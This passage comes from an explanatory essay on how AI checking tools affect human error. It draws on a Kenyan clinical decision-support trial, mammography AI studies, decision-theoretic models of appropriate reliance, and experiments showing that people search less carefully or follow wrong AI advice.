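In the first month after the program was installed, treatment errors were only 4% lower with AI Consult, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed clinicians to encourage their colleagues, offered individual coaching and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% in the comparison group. In the formula for errors left over, this corresponds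 to a rise in *a*, the share of correct warnings that people act on. An organisation can apparently raise *a* considerably through management, but a clinic that only installs the software should not expect the 13% reduction.

Visits with a green signal still contained errors. Across both groups, physicians found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits where the program's final output on diagnosis was green, whether or not the clinician could see it. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%. Staff also reported three safety incidents in which the program failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where a clinician prescribed a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The colours were still informative, because errors were much more common after red outputs, at 46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment.

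### From better decisions to patients' health

The 2026 trial tested whether better decisions led to better health. Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the program, for both diagnoses and treatment plans.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the program and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Yet the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians (odds ratio 0.77). The confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial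 did not establish a benefit.

#### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The comparison group did better on the raw percentages, but the AI group did better on the adjusted ratio, most likely because the two groups saw patients at a different mix of clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, who ended up unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% in the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw percentages partly reflect where each group worked.

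A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| Treatment failures | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The check reduces failures at both clinics, but the combined figures make it look harmful because most of the check group attended the clinic with sicker patients. An adjusted analysis avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic.

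The adjusted estimate in the Kenyan trial corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the program, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The program cost about four cents per patient. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, but in the 2025 study clinicians with the program took about three minutes longer per visit, so it is unclear how much time the program adds.

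#### Sound alerts that clinicians did not follow

Clinicians' responses to the alerts may have limited the benefit. Although experts judged most of the red alerts they reviewed to be sound, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth and ignored 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. On this evidence, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance, and defenders of AI checking can argue that the check could do more than it did in the trial.

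However, Njeri told NPR that the program's recommendations are seldom wrong but help her only about half the time. The experts also judged 4.2% of the red alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians who followed every alert would correct more errors but also follow this bad advice.

### Average cases and unusual ones

Critics who accept all these results can still object that they describe average cases, which can hide harm in unusual ones. The Kenyan trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency treatment. Sánchez adds that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect benefits but seldom to detect harms.

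The mammography studies do report results by type of tumour. Invasive lobular cancers are often hard to see on a mammogram, and triple-negative cancers are an aggressive type that lacks the three markers many treatments target. MASAI and the study by Lehnen and colleagues used essentially the same AI system, but their results point in opposite directions:

| Type of cancer | MASAI: found with AI and without AI | Lehnen and colleagues: found by AI and by an average radiologist |
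|---|---|---|
| Invasive lobular | 31 and 40 | 13 and 7, of 14 |
| Triple-negative | 16 and 6 | 8 and 10, of 12 |

In MASAI, AI-supported screening found fewer lobular cancers and more triple-negative ones than standard screening. In the German study, the AI did better than radiologists on lobular cancers and worse on triple-negative ones. There were too few of these cancers to show which pattern is real. Even a larger study of tumour types would not answer the critics' question, because an uncommon tumour is not necessarily unfamiliar to an AI trained on more than 10,000 confirmed cancers.

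Better software may not help with the cases that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of this AI on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update mainly improved performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding, so it would have done little to reduce *c*, the AI's miss rate on errors that the person missed.

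Defenders of AI checking argue that it may help most with unusual cases that are unfamiliar to the person but not to the AI. The infant in Nairobi had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Njeri thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his high heart rate prompted her to check his heart. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a check should catch this kind of error.

Interval cancers include missed cancers of every type, so a check that did serious harm in unusual cases should have increased them. In MASAI, the AI group had no clear rise or fall in interval cancers overall, and it had fewer of the types with a poorer outlook (43, against 59 in the control group). A small increase in one rare type could still have gone unnoticed.

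Clinics can sometimes discover that inputs are unfamiliar to an AI before the AI affects patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, in which its output did not influence care. The live scans differed enough from the earlier data that the AI's thresholds needed resetting. Such monitoring can detect a change that affects thousands of scans but is unlikely to detect a single odd case.

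Finally, defenders can argue that the gains on ordinary cases outweigh the losses on unusual ones. In the earlier hypothetical, one input in ten was unfamiliar to the AI, and the person searched less carefully because of the check. The check prevented about twelve errors on familiar inputs for each one it added on unfamiliar inputs, so the added errors would have to be about twelve times as harmful, on average, to cancel the benefit. If errors were three times as common on unfamiliar inputs, the added errors would need to be only about four times as harmful.

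## The case that reliance is reasonable when it matches the AI's accuracy

Clinicians in the Kenyan trial ignored many correct alerts, while the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed many wrong ones. Advice to trust the software more would have helped the clinicians but harmed the students. Some researchers conclude that neither trust nor distrust is a mistake in itself, and that reliance is reasonable when people follow an AI on the kinds of input where it is usually right and look for errors themselves where it is often wrong. On this view, a clinician who stops double-checking routine prescriptions may be using her time well.

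### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers usually define over-reliance as accepting a wrong AI output and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that these definitions lead to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more often. Yet when researchers apply the usual definitions to such experiments, they trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less often.

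One problem with the usual definition of over-reliance is that it judges decisions in hindsight. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of the cases where it disagrees with a clinician, and she has no way to tell which cases make up the other 10%. Her best policy is to follow it every time, but the definition would count a tenth of those decisions as over-reliance. Better judgement would not have prevented these errors, because she lacked the information to identify them.

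Guo and colleagues instead define a person's reliance level over many cases, as the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer over their own. The appropriate level is the one a perfectly rational person would reach after seeing the same cases and the same two answers to each. People over-rely if their level is higher than this and under-rely if it is lower.

A person can also follow the AI as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. To measure this, the researchers calculate how well a rational person would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The real person's shortfall from that score is "discrimination loss". "Reliance loss" is the gap between that score and the best a rational person could do if they could choose how often to follow the AI.

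Suppose a clinician and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and one of them is right each time. In 60 cases of a recognisable kind, the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, the clinician is right 90% of the time. She would get 90 cases right by following the AI on the 60 and her own judgement on the 40, and 58 by always following the AI. If she follows the AI on 60 cases picked at random, she relies on it the right number of times but gets only about 52 cases right, fewer than if she had always followed it.

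An experiment by Bansal and colleagues had a similar result. People answered questions from a law school admission test with AI advice, and Bansal's team suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on it. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so making participants more sceptical in general would have helped them little. Guo's team measured these losses against an estimate of the best performance a rational person could achieve. Their main estimate was generous because it came from the same data as the participants' behaviour, but a stricter one led to the same conclusions.

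This measure applies only when the person and the AI disagree, so it leaves out cases where the check misses an error and the two in effect agree on a wrong answer. It can show how well people respond to warnings, but not whether they searched less because they expected one.

### When a search is worth the time

Searching carefully for errors takes time, so a rational person does it only when the expected loss from an undetected error outweighs that time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) works this out for someone reviewing an AI's draft. The same reasoning applies to someone deciding how carefully to search her own work before an AI checks it. For her, the relevant error rate is the chance that an error would survive the AI check if she did not search.

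Suppose a full search takes 27 minutes and finds any error, and an error that escapes costs 600 minutes. (Lijo used these costs in an experiment with AI reviewers.) A search then pays when the chance of a surviving error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. Suppose also that 95% of inputs are familiar to the AI and have a 2% error rate, while 5% are unfamiliar to it and have a 30% rate. The average is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%,

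so the expected loss from not searching is 0.034 × 600, or about 20 minutes. That is less than 27, and a person who cannot tell the two kinds of input apart should never search. On the unfamiliar inputs, however, the expected loss is 180 minutes, more than six times the cost of the search she skips.

| Policy over 1,000 inputs | Minutes spent searching | Errors that escape | Total cost in minutes |
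|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0 | 34 | 20,400 |
| Always search | 27,000 | 0 | 27,000 |
| Search only unfamiliar inputs | 1,350 | 19 | 12,750 |

The person who never searches has reasoned correctly from what she knows, yet 15 of her 34 errors come from the 50 unfamiliar inputs. If she could tell which inputs were unfamiliar, she could cut her total cost by more than a third. Even a weak hint is worth acting on if it raises the chance that an input is unfamiliar from 5% to about 9%, because the error rate then passes the 4.5% threshold for searching. A warning from the AI about unfamiliar inputs could therefore be useful even if most of the inputs it marked were familiar.

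The conclusion also depends on the stakes. If missing an error is worse than losing about 800 minutes, she should search everything. Many medical errors are far worse than that, so the argument for never searching is strongest where mistakes do little harm.

#### Partial searches

People can also search briefly, and Lijo's main model allows for this. The chance of finding an error that is present rises with the time spent, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. After *V* minutes, it is

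1 − e^(−*V*/κ),

where κ (kappa) is the average time needed to find an error. Lijo sets κ at 5 minutes and the cost of repairing an error, once found, at 10. An escaped error again costs 600. It is then not worth searching at all if the error rate is below about 0.85%. Above that, the best search lasts longer as the error rate rises, and it always leaves errors in 0.85% of the work.

With the error rates from the example, the best search time is about 4 minutes for familiar inputs and 18 for unfamiliar ones, which leaves the same share of each with an undetected error. Someone who cannot tell them apart would search every input for about 7 minutes. That would remove three quarters of the errors in both kinds of input, leaving errors in 7.5% of unfamiliar inputs and 0.5% of familiar ones, a 15-fold difference.

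In the model, a well-informed person searches less as the AI improves, so she finishes sooner. The reduced searching offsets the AI's improvement, and she lets through as many errors as before, until the AI becomes so accurate that she stops searching altogether. Less searching is therefore not enough to show that an AI check has made someone's work worse.

### Mistaken beliefs and misplaced costs

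People can match their reliance to an AI's accuracy only if they know roughly what that accuracy is. In Lijo's model, someone who thinks the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does can lose about 34 minutes per task, counting escaped errors as lost time. Someone who thinks it makes ten times as many errors as it does loses only about 7 minutes, so underestimating an AI's accuracy is safer than overestimating it.

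Lijo tested what happens when an AI reviewer overestimates the accuracy of the work it checks. The reviewer checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI, 30% of which contained a planted error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it let no errors through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values stated in its instructions, searching less saved 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of losses. The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the whole loss came from searching less.

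The reviewer was in much the same position as a person who relies on an average rate of 3.4% for an input where the real rate is 30%. But the reviewer was a single AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so the experiment does not show how people behave.

An organisation can estimate an error rate by auditing finished work. Lijo calculates that about 67 consecutive audits without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 4.5%. But in the example, a random sample of 67 inputs would include only three or four unfamiliar ones. The organisation could have good evidence that the average error rate is low but almost none about the inputs where the AI does badly.

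Rational behaviour can also change abruptly. In Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, a tiny change in ability can move a worker from thoroughly verifying the AI's output to not verifying it at all. In the all-or-nothing example, if a software update lowered the average error rate from 4.6% to 4.4%, a rational person would go from searching everything to searching nothing, and the share of work with an escaped error would rise from zero to 4.4%. Huang and colleagues likewise find that a more capable AI can lower the quality of work from people who are poor at detecting its errors.

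Another problem arises when the person who decides whether to search bears only part of the loss. If a clinician loses only 60 of the 600 minutes to an escaped error and her patient bears the rest, a search is worth her time only when the error rate is above 45%. She would then skip it even on inputs she knew to be unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues suggest that employers reward verification they can observe, and in their model this makes more workers verify. In practice, workers might only appear to verify, as Bainbridge warned about operators' logs.

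To illustrate how their model could use real data, Huang and colleagues took one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, compared with 14 for the AI alone. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time per case. A difference of two cases could easily be chance. Even if it were real, the clinician might have trusted the AI too much, or might have decided that the time saved was worth slightly lower accuracy. Accuracy and time alone can't show whether the clinician relied on the AI too much, because that also depends on how much harm an error does and who bears it.

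### What AI developers say about reliance

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, takes a similar position. It states that people can healthily depend on a source they cannot easily verify, such as a good doctor or an encyclopedia, if the source is reliable and their trust is "suitably sensitive to this reliability".

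Askell and colleagues also say that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve. This standard involves more than accuracy, because a medical student could rely on an AI check exactly as much as its accuracy warranted and still regret it later if she had wanted to learn to find the errors herself.

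OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses reliance partly by asking models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change the user's behaviour, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. This resembles the reasoning about search costs, since a warning is useful when it changes whether a person looks again. But OpenAI also wants models to avoid percentages unless asked, and a user can't tell from a phrase such as "I think" whether the error rate is above or below 4.5%. An AI check that raises no warning may also express no uncertainty.

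Both documents describe intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always match it. The companies also earn money when people rely on their products. Their statements are evidence of what they regard as acceptable, but not of how people use the models.

### Habit and lost practice

One objection is that people do not choose how much to rely on an AI by calculation. Few know the error rates, and most fall into habits. The models also treat the ability to find errors as fixed, although people maintain it partly by searching. Suppose lack of practice doubled κ, the average time needed to find an error, from 5 minutes to 10. Twice as many errors would escape, even if the person searched for the optimal time. The optimal search time on a familiar input would also fall from about 4 minutes to less than 2, which would give the person even less practice. Each decision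 to search less could be reasonable given the person's skill at the time, but together these decisions could make the person much worse at finding errors.

Defenders can answer the point about habit fairly easily, because a standard for judging reliance doesn't have to describe how people come to rely on AI, and habit can lead to roughly the right level of reliance without any calculation. Lijo also cites experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people did weigh the effort of checking against the stakes.

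The best reply to the point about practice is to count it as a benefit of searching. In the all-or-nothing example, a search takes 27 minutes and prevents an average loss of about 20 minutes, so each search wastes 6 to 7 minutes on average. If the practice saves more than that later, she should search. She could also search one input in twenty at random, which would lose her about 20 seconds per input on average. That would give her some practice and show her how often errors survive the AI check.

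But to apply this reply, someone has to know how fast skill fades without practice and how much harm its loss would do. The managers in Gan and Gan's model knew both and still let practice lapse. An employee who expects to change jobs has even less reason to maintain skills that mainly benefit her employer. Random searches would also give her little practice on unusual cases, because only two or three of the 50 inputs she searched in every 1,000 would be unfamiliar to the AI.

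## Whether people search less carefully when an AI will check

A rational person would often search less if a good checker were in place. How much less people actually search helps determine how far *m′* (their miss rate when they expect a check) rises above *m* (their miss rate when working alone). In several experiments, people missed many more errors when a tool was on but gave no warning than when they had no tool. It is less clear that reduced searching caused the extra misses.

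### Acting on warnings and relaxing without them

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is acting on a checker's warning, from reliance, which is relaxing when the checker gives no warning. This meaning of "reliance" is narrower than the usual one of depending on an AI's output. In the formula for remaining errors, *a* is compliance with correct warnings, and reliance raises *m′*.

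A person can trust a system's silence without trusting its warnings, or the reverse. Someone whose smoke alarm goes off whenever they make toast, but has never missed a fire, may ignore the alarm when it sounds and still sleep soundly when it is quiet. Both responses make sense, because frequent false alarms make a warning weaker evidence of a fire, and rare misses make silence stronger evidence that there isn't one.

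Early mammography software had a similar record. One program marked about 90% of cancers in an early evaluation, but it also put an average of two marks on each woman's X-rays, even though most women had no cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, suggest that radiologists may often have learned more from the absence of marks than from their presence.

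### Spelling checkers and prescribing alerts

In an early experiment, 65 students edited a business letter in Microsoft Word, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that the checker underlined, five that it missed (such as "role-out" for "roll-out") and five correct passages that it wrongly underlined. Among students with high verbal test scores, those using the checker left in nearly twice as many of the errors it missed as those working without it. The high scorers using the checker did no better on these errors than students with low scores.

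In the prescribing experiment described earlier, medical students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of scenarios without software and 78% when the software failed to flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, used the computer's logs to see whether students had opened the drug reference page that would have exposed the error. They left out scenarios in which the researchers had interrupted the student, so the miss rates differ slightly from the earlier ones:

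| | No software | Software failed to flag the error |
|---|---|---|
| Student opened the relevant page | 47% | 15% |
| Missed the error after opening it | 35% | 46% |
| Missed the error without opening it | 58% | 83% |
| Missed the error overall | 47% | 77% |

Students looked up the unsafe medicine only a third as often when the software was on but had not flagged it. This explains only part of the 30-percentage-point increase in missed errors. If students had looked it up in 15% of scenarios, but their miss rates with and without a lookup had stayed the same as when they had no software, they would have missed 54% of errors. That accounts for 7 of the 30 points. Instead using the miss rates from when the software failed raises this to 12 points.

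The rest of the increase came from students who made the same choice about the page but still missed more errors. Some may have thought less about whether the medicine was safe, and others may have had a doubt and dropped it when no alert appeared. Both would look the same in the logs.

Overload seems a less likely cause. Lyell and colleagues found that neither interrupting students nor giving them eight medicines to prescribe instead of three significantly changed how many errors they missed. In a further analysis of the same experiment, students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. This fits with people making less effort, although a student who never notices a problem also has less to think about.

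The comparison may exaggerate how much the software reduced look-ups. In the scenarios without it, the researchers told students it was off and advised them to use the drug reference. That reminder may have made them more careful than they would normally be when working alone.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The mammography experiments tested professionals instead of students. Alberdi's team asked 20 mammogram readers to examine 60 women's X-rays with the software's marks. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the team had deliberately chosen many cancers that the software failed to mark. When the readers did surprisingly badly, the team gave the same X-rays to 19 other readers without the marks.

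| Cancers in the test | Missed by readers with the software | Missed by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 19% | 10% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 47% | 34% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 79% | 54% |

Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers missed 67% of unmarked cancers with the software and 46% without it, but this comparison includes only five cancers.

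The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with the software also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 percentage points, which a lack of marks cannot explain. That gap could be due to chance. If it instead reflects a general difference between the groups, only about 16 of the 25 extra percentage points on unmarked cancers could be due to the software.

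The lack of marks also spared some healthy women further tests. Among healthy women whose X-rays had no marks, readers with the software asked 6% to return for tests, compared with 12% for readers without it. Readers apparently treated unmarked X-rays as more likely to be normal, which also left some cancers undetected.

Experience had given them reason to do so. All 20 had used the software in an earlier British trial, where each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers with no marks. The new set had nine such cancers among its 27 unmarked cases, and nobody had told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten who answered questions about the change afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful. People who use an AI check could be in the same position if their work shifts towards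 inputs unfamiliar to the AI.

Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers had searched unmarked X-rays less or had dropped their doubts about them, but data from the earlier trial give some support to the second explanation. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman's X-rays without the software tended to move towards not recalling her when they used it. Some of these changes may be random, since experts often change their minds when they see the same case twice.

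#### Different effects on different readers

In the earlier trial, 50 readers examined 180 women's X-rays both with and without the software, at least a week apart, which avoided comparing different groups of people. The trial found no significant effect on the share of cancers that readers detected, but Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, found that this average may have hidden opposing effects.

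Readers were ranked by how well they told cancers from normal cases without the software. With the software, the 44 lower-ranked readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher. The six best readers' detection rate for the 15 harder cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower with it (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the harder ones.

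With the software, the best readers lost about 13 correct readings out of 90, while the others gained about 32 out of 1,980, so it added more correct decisions than it removed. But a clinic most needs its best readers for the harder cancers.

The finding is exploratory, because the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared. The best readers may also have been partly lucky when they read without the software, in which case they would have done worse the second time anyway. They detected 40% of the harder cancers without the software, compared with about 31% for all readers. If that advantage was entirely luck, a return to the average would explain roughly 10 points of the 14.5-point drop. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that luck had much influence, because readers' ranks were only weakly related to the share of cancers they detected.

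### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

People who make less effort might spend less time or look at less of the material. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) measured both in *Lean back or lean in?*. Forty-two students inspected 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small square that students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where the students looked.

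Some students worked alone. Others believed that a robot had inspected each board before them, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, but five defects in the last quarter were not marked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, a miss rate of about 15%, and students working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of about 34%.

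Yet the two groups uncovered similar areas of the boards, spent similar amounts of time on them, and rated their own effort similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students who worked after the robot kept moving the square over the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. Pilots have similarly looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

Practice could also explain the result. Before the last quarter of the experiment, students working alone had been finding defects for themselves, while the others had mostly seen defects that were already marked. This second group may have been trying just as hard but have become worse at spotting defects. The evidence for any difference is also fairly weak. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-sided test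 would give about 0.07.

These students also worked after the machine, whereas someone who uses an AI check works before it. An earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey used a similar order with two people. Participants who inspected products after a colleague who made almost no errors checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who inspected alone. The effect may therefore not require a machine.

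### Less effort when the AI is confident

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) provides more recent evidence. In its 2024 online experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They also saw an estimate of how likely each statement was to be true, which the researchers derived from GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. The researchers adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of statements rated 80% likely were true.

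In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. In the second stage, about 2,000 other people judged some statements with the AI's estimate and some without it. With the estimate, they spent an average of 45 seconds per statement instead of 48, and reported using outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%. They still got more answers right (72% instead of 69%), because the AI's information improved their accuracy more than the reduced effort lowered it.

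The researchers also estimated how often people would have been right using only what they had found themselves. Seeing the AI's estimate lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points overall. The largest drop was 2.7 points, on statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true. On statements it rated more than 75% likely, people spent seven fewer seconds but lost only 0.3 points, so much of the effort they gave up had apparently not been making them more accurate.

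This calculation assumes that time spent, use of a search link and reported use of outside sources capture all relevant changes in effort. If people can look at a circuit board for just as long but with less attention, they can probably do the same with a web page, and these measures would not detect the difference. The results also average over all the statements on which the AI was confident, most of which it got right, so they do not show how many more errors people missed when the AI was confident and wrong.

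The people who made less effort also followed the AI too little. When it rated a statement less than 33% or more than 69% likely to be true, they would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. People can therefore search less without deferring to it too much.

Other tasks may produce larger effects. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced effort by nearly 40%. Participants made more accurate decisions overall when the AI was less precise.

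### How much of the effect comes from searching less

A tool can also make people miss more errors by drawing their attention to the wrong place, even if they are just as willing to search. The false alarms in the prescribing experiment may have done this. The same may be true of the spelling checker, which underlined correct passages in the same letter as the errors it missed, and of the circuit boards, which had red marks near the unmarked defects.

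In the mammography results, the software raised misses by 25 percentage points when it made no marks on an X-ray, compared with 13 when it marked the wrong part. This suggests that readers took the lack of marks as reassurance, because wrong marks should have done more harm if distraction were the main cause. The comparison is rough, since the two groups contained different cancers and the unmarked ones were harder to detect.

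None of these experiments isolates the effect of expecting a later check, because people could see the tool's output, or see that there was none, while they were still working. One way to isolate it is to use a sham check, which people expect but which never gives a warning.

The closest evidence from everyday work comes from Kenyan clinicians who used AI Consult. Their red alerts fell, although the coaching they received may have outweighed any tendency to be less careful.

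The experiments still give a rough idea of how large the effect could be. Miss rates rose from 49% to 78% in the prescribing experiment, from 46% to 67% for unmarked cancers that were probably visible, and from 15% to 34% for the circuit boards. If these figures represent *m* and *m′*, people missed between 1.5 and 2.2 times as many errors with the tool. A check would then have to correct between 31% and 55% of the errors people missed to leave no more errors than there would be without the tool. If a person acts on 70% of correct warnings, the AI would have to miss fewer than about 55% of those errors in the most favourable case and fewer than about 22% in the least favourable.

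The increase is probably smaller when the AI checks only after the person has committed to an answer. The lack of a warning then cannot reassure her while she is still working, although it may stop her from going back to something she was unsure about. In these experiments, fewer look-ups explained less than half of the increase among the medical students, and the circuit-board inspectors searched for just as long, so reassurance may account for much of the increase. A clinic could therefore reduce the harm by hiding the AI's output until the clinician has recorded her diagnosis and any doubts about it.

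## Whether people overrule an AI that is wrong

When an AI check wrongly flags correct work, people may make a commission error by giving up the right answer, even if they searched for errors as carefully as ever. In most experiments on commission errors, the AI gives its advice before people answer, but in a few recent ones, people answered first and the AI then contradicted them.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

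A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles of this type in three experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. Participants could ask a ChatGPT assistant about each puzzle and were free to ignore what it said. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

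The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no assistant:

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Assistant's answer followed, when people asked for it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

People who asked the assistant and got a wrong answer followed it about four times out of five, yet wrong answers lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points. One reason is that people asked the assistant about only half of the puzzles, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it would give one. Another is that many would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. They would otherwise have answered correctly in perhaps only a third of the cases where they followed a wrong answer.

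The rate at which people follow wrong advice can therefore exaggerate the harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for questions on which an AI had low confidence. People who saw the AI's two candidate answers adopted its wrong suggestions 61% of the time, but they were no less accurate on those questions than people without AI.

Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, far more often than a useful product would be, which exaggerates the total harm from wrong answers. Even so, people with the assistant got about 51% of puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for people without it. If their behaviour had stayed the same, they would have matched the people without it even if the assistant had been right on only 36% of puzzles, and they would have scored about 69% if it had been right on 95%.

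These experiments probably understate how readily people would follow any single wrong answer from a reliable AI. An assistant that gets every second puzzle wrong gives people many chances to notice its mistakes and become wary. But the wrong answers in these experiments were also the ones people find most tempting, and some real AI mistakes are easier to spot.

### Time limits, rewards and feedback

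In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they asked the assistant for an answer and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time, about the same as people with unlimited time (75%). The time limit did make people less accurate. On a puzzle without the assistant, accuracy fell from 47% to 33%. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, accuracy on puzzles where it was wrong fell from 20% to 12%.

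Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one after seeing inaccurate AI advice. A time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may have nothing to do with the AI, since experts can judge the same image differently two weeks apart.

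Shaw and Nave's third experiment had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they consulted the AI and its answer was wrong, they overruled it 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

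However, rewards and feedback also helped people when they had no AI assistant, raising accuracy from 42% to 64%. On puzzles where the assistant was wrong, accuracy rose from 31% to 46%. The assistant's wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with rewards and feedback and 12 points without them. That difference could be chance, because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

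Feedback in a clinic is rarely as clear as it was for Shaw and Nave's participants, who learned at once whether each answer was right. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and her co-authors, in which an AI wrongly labelled patients with a fictitious disease as highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the supposedly sensitive one. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors did not notice this either. They had to infer the AI's mistake from a pattern of recoveries.

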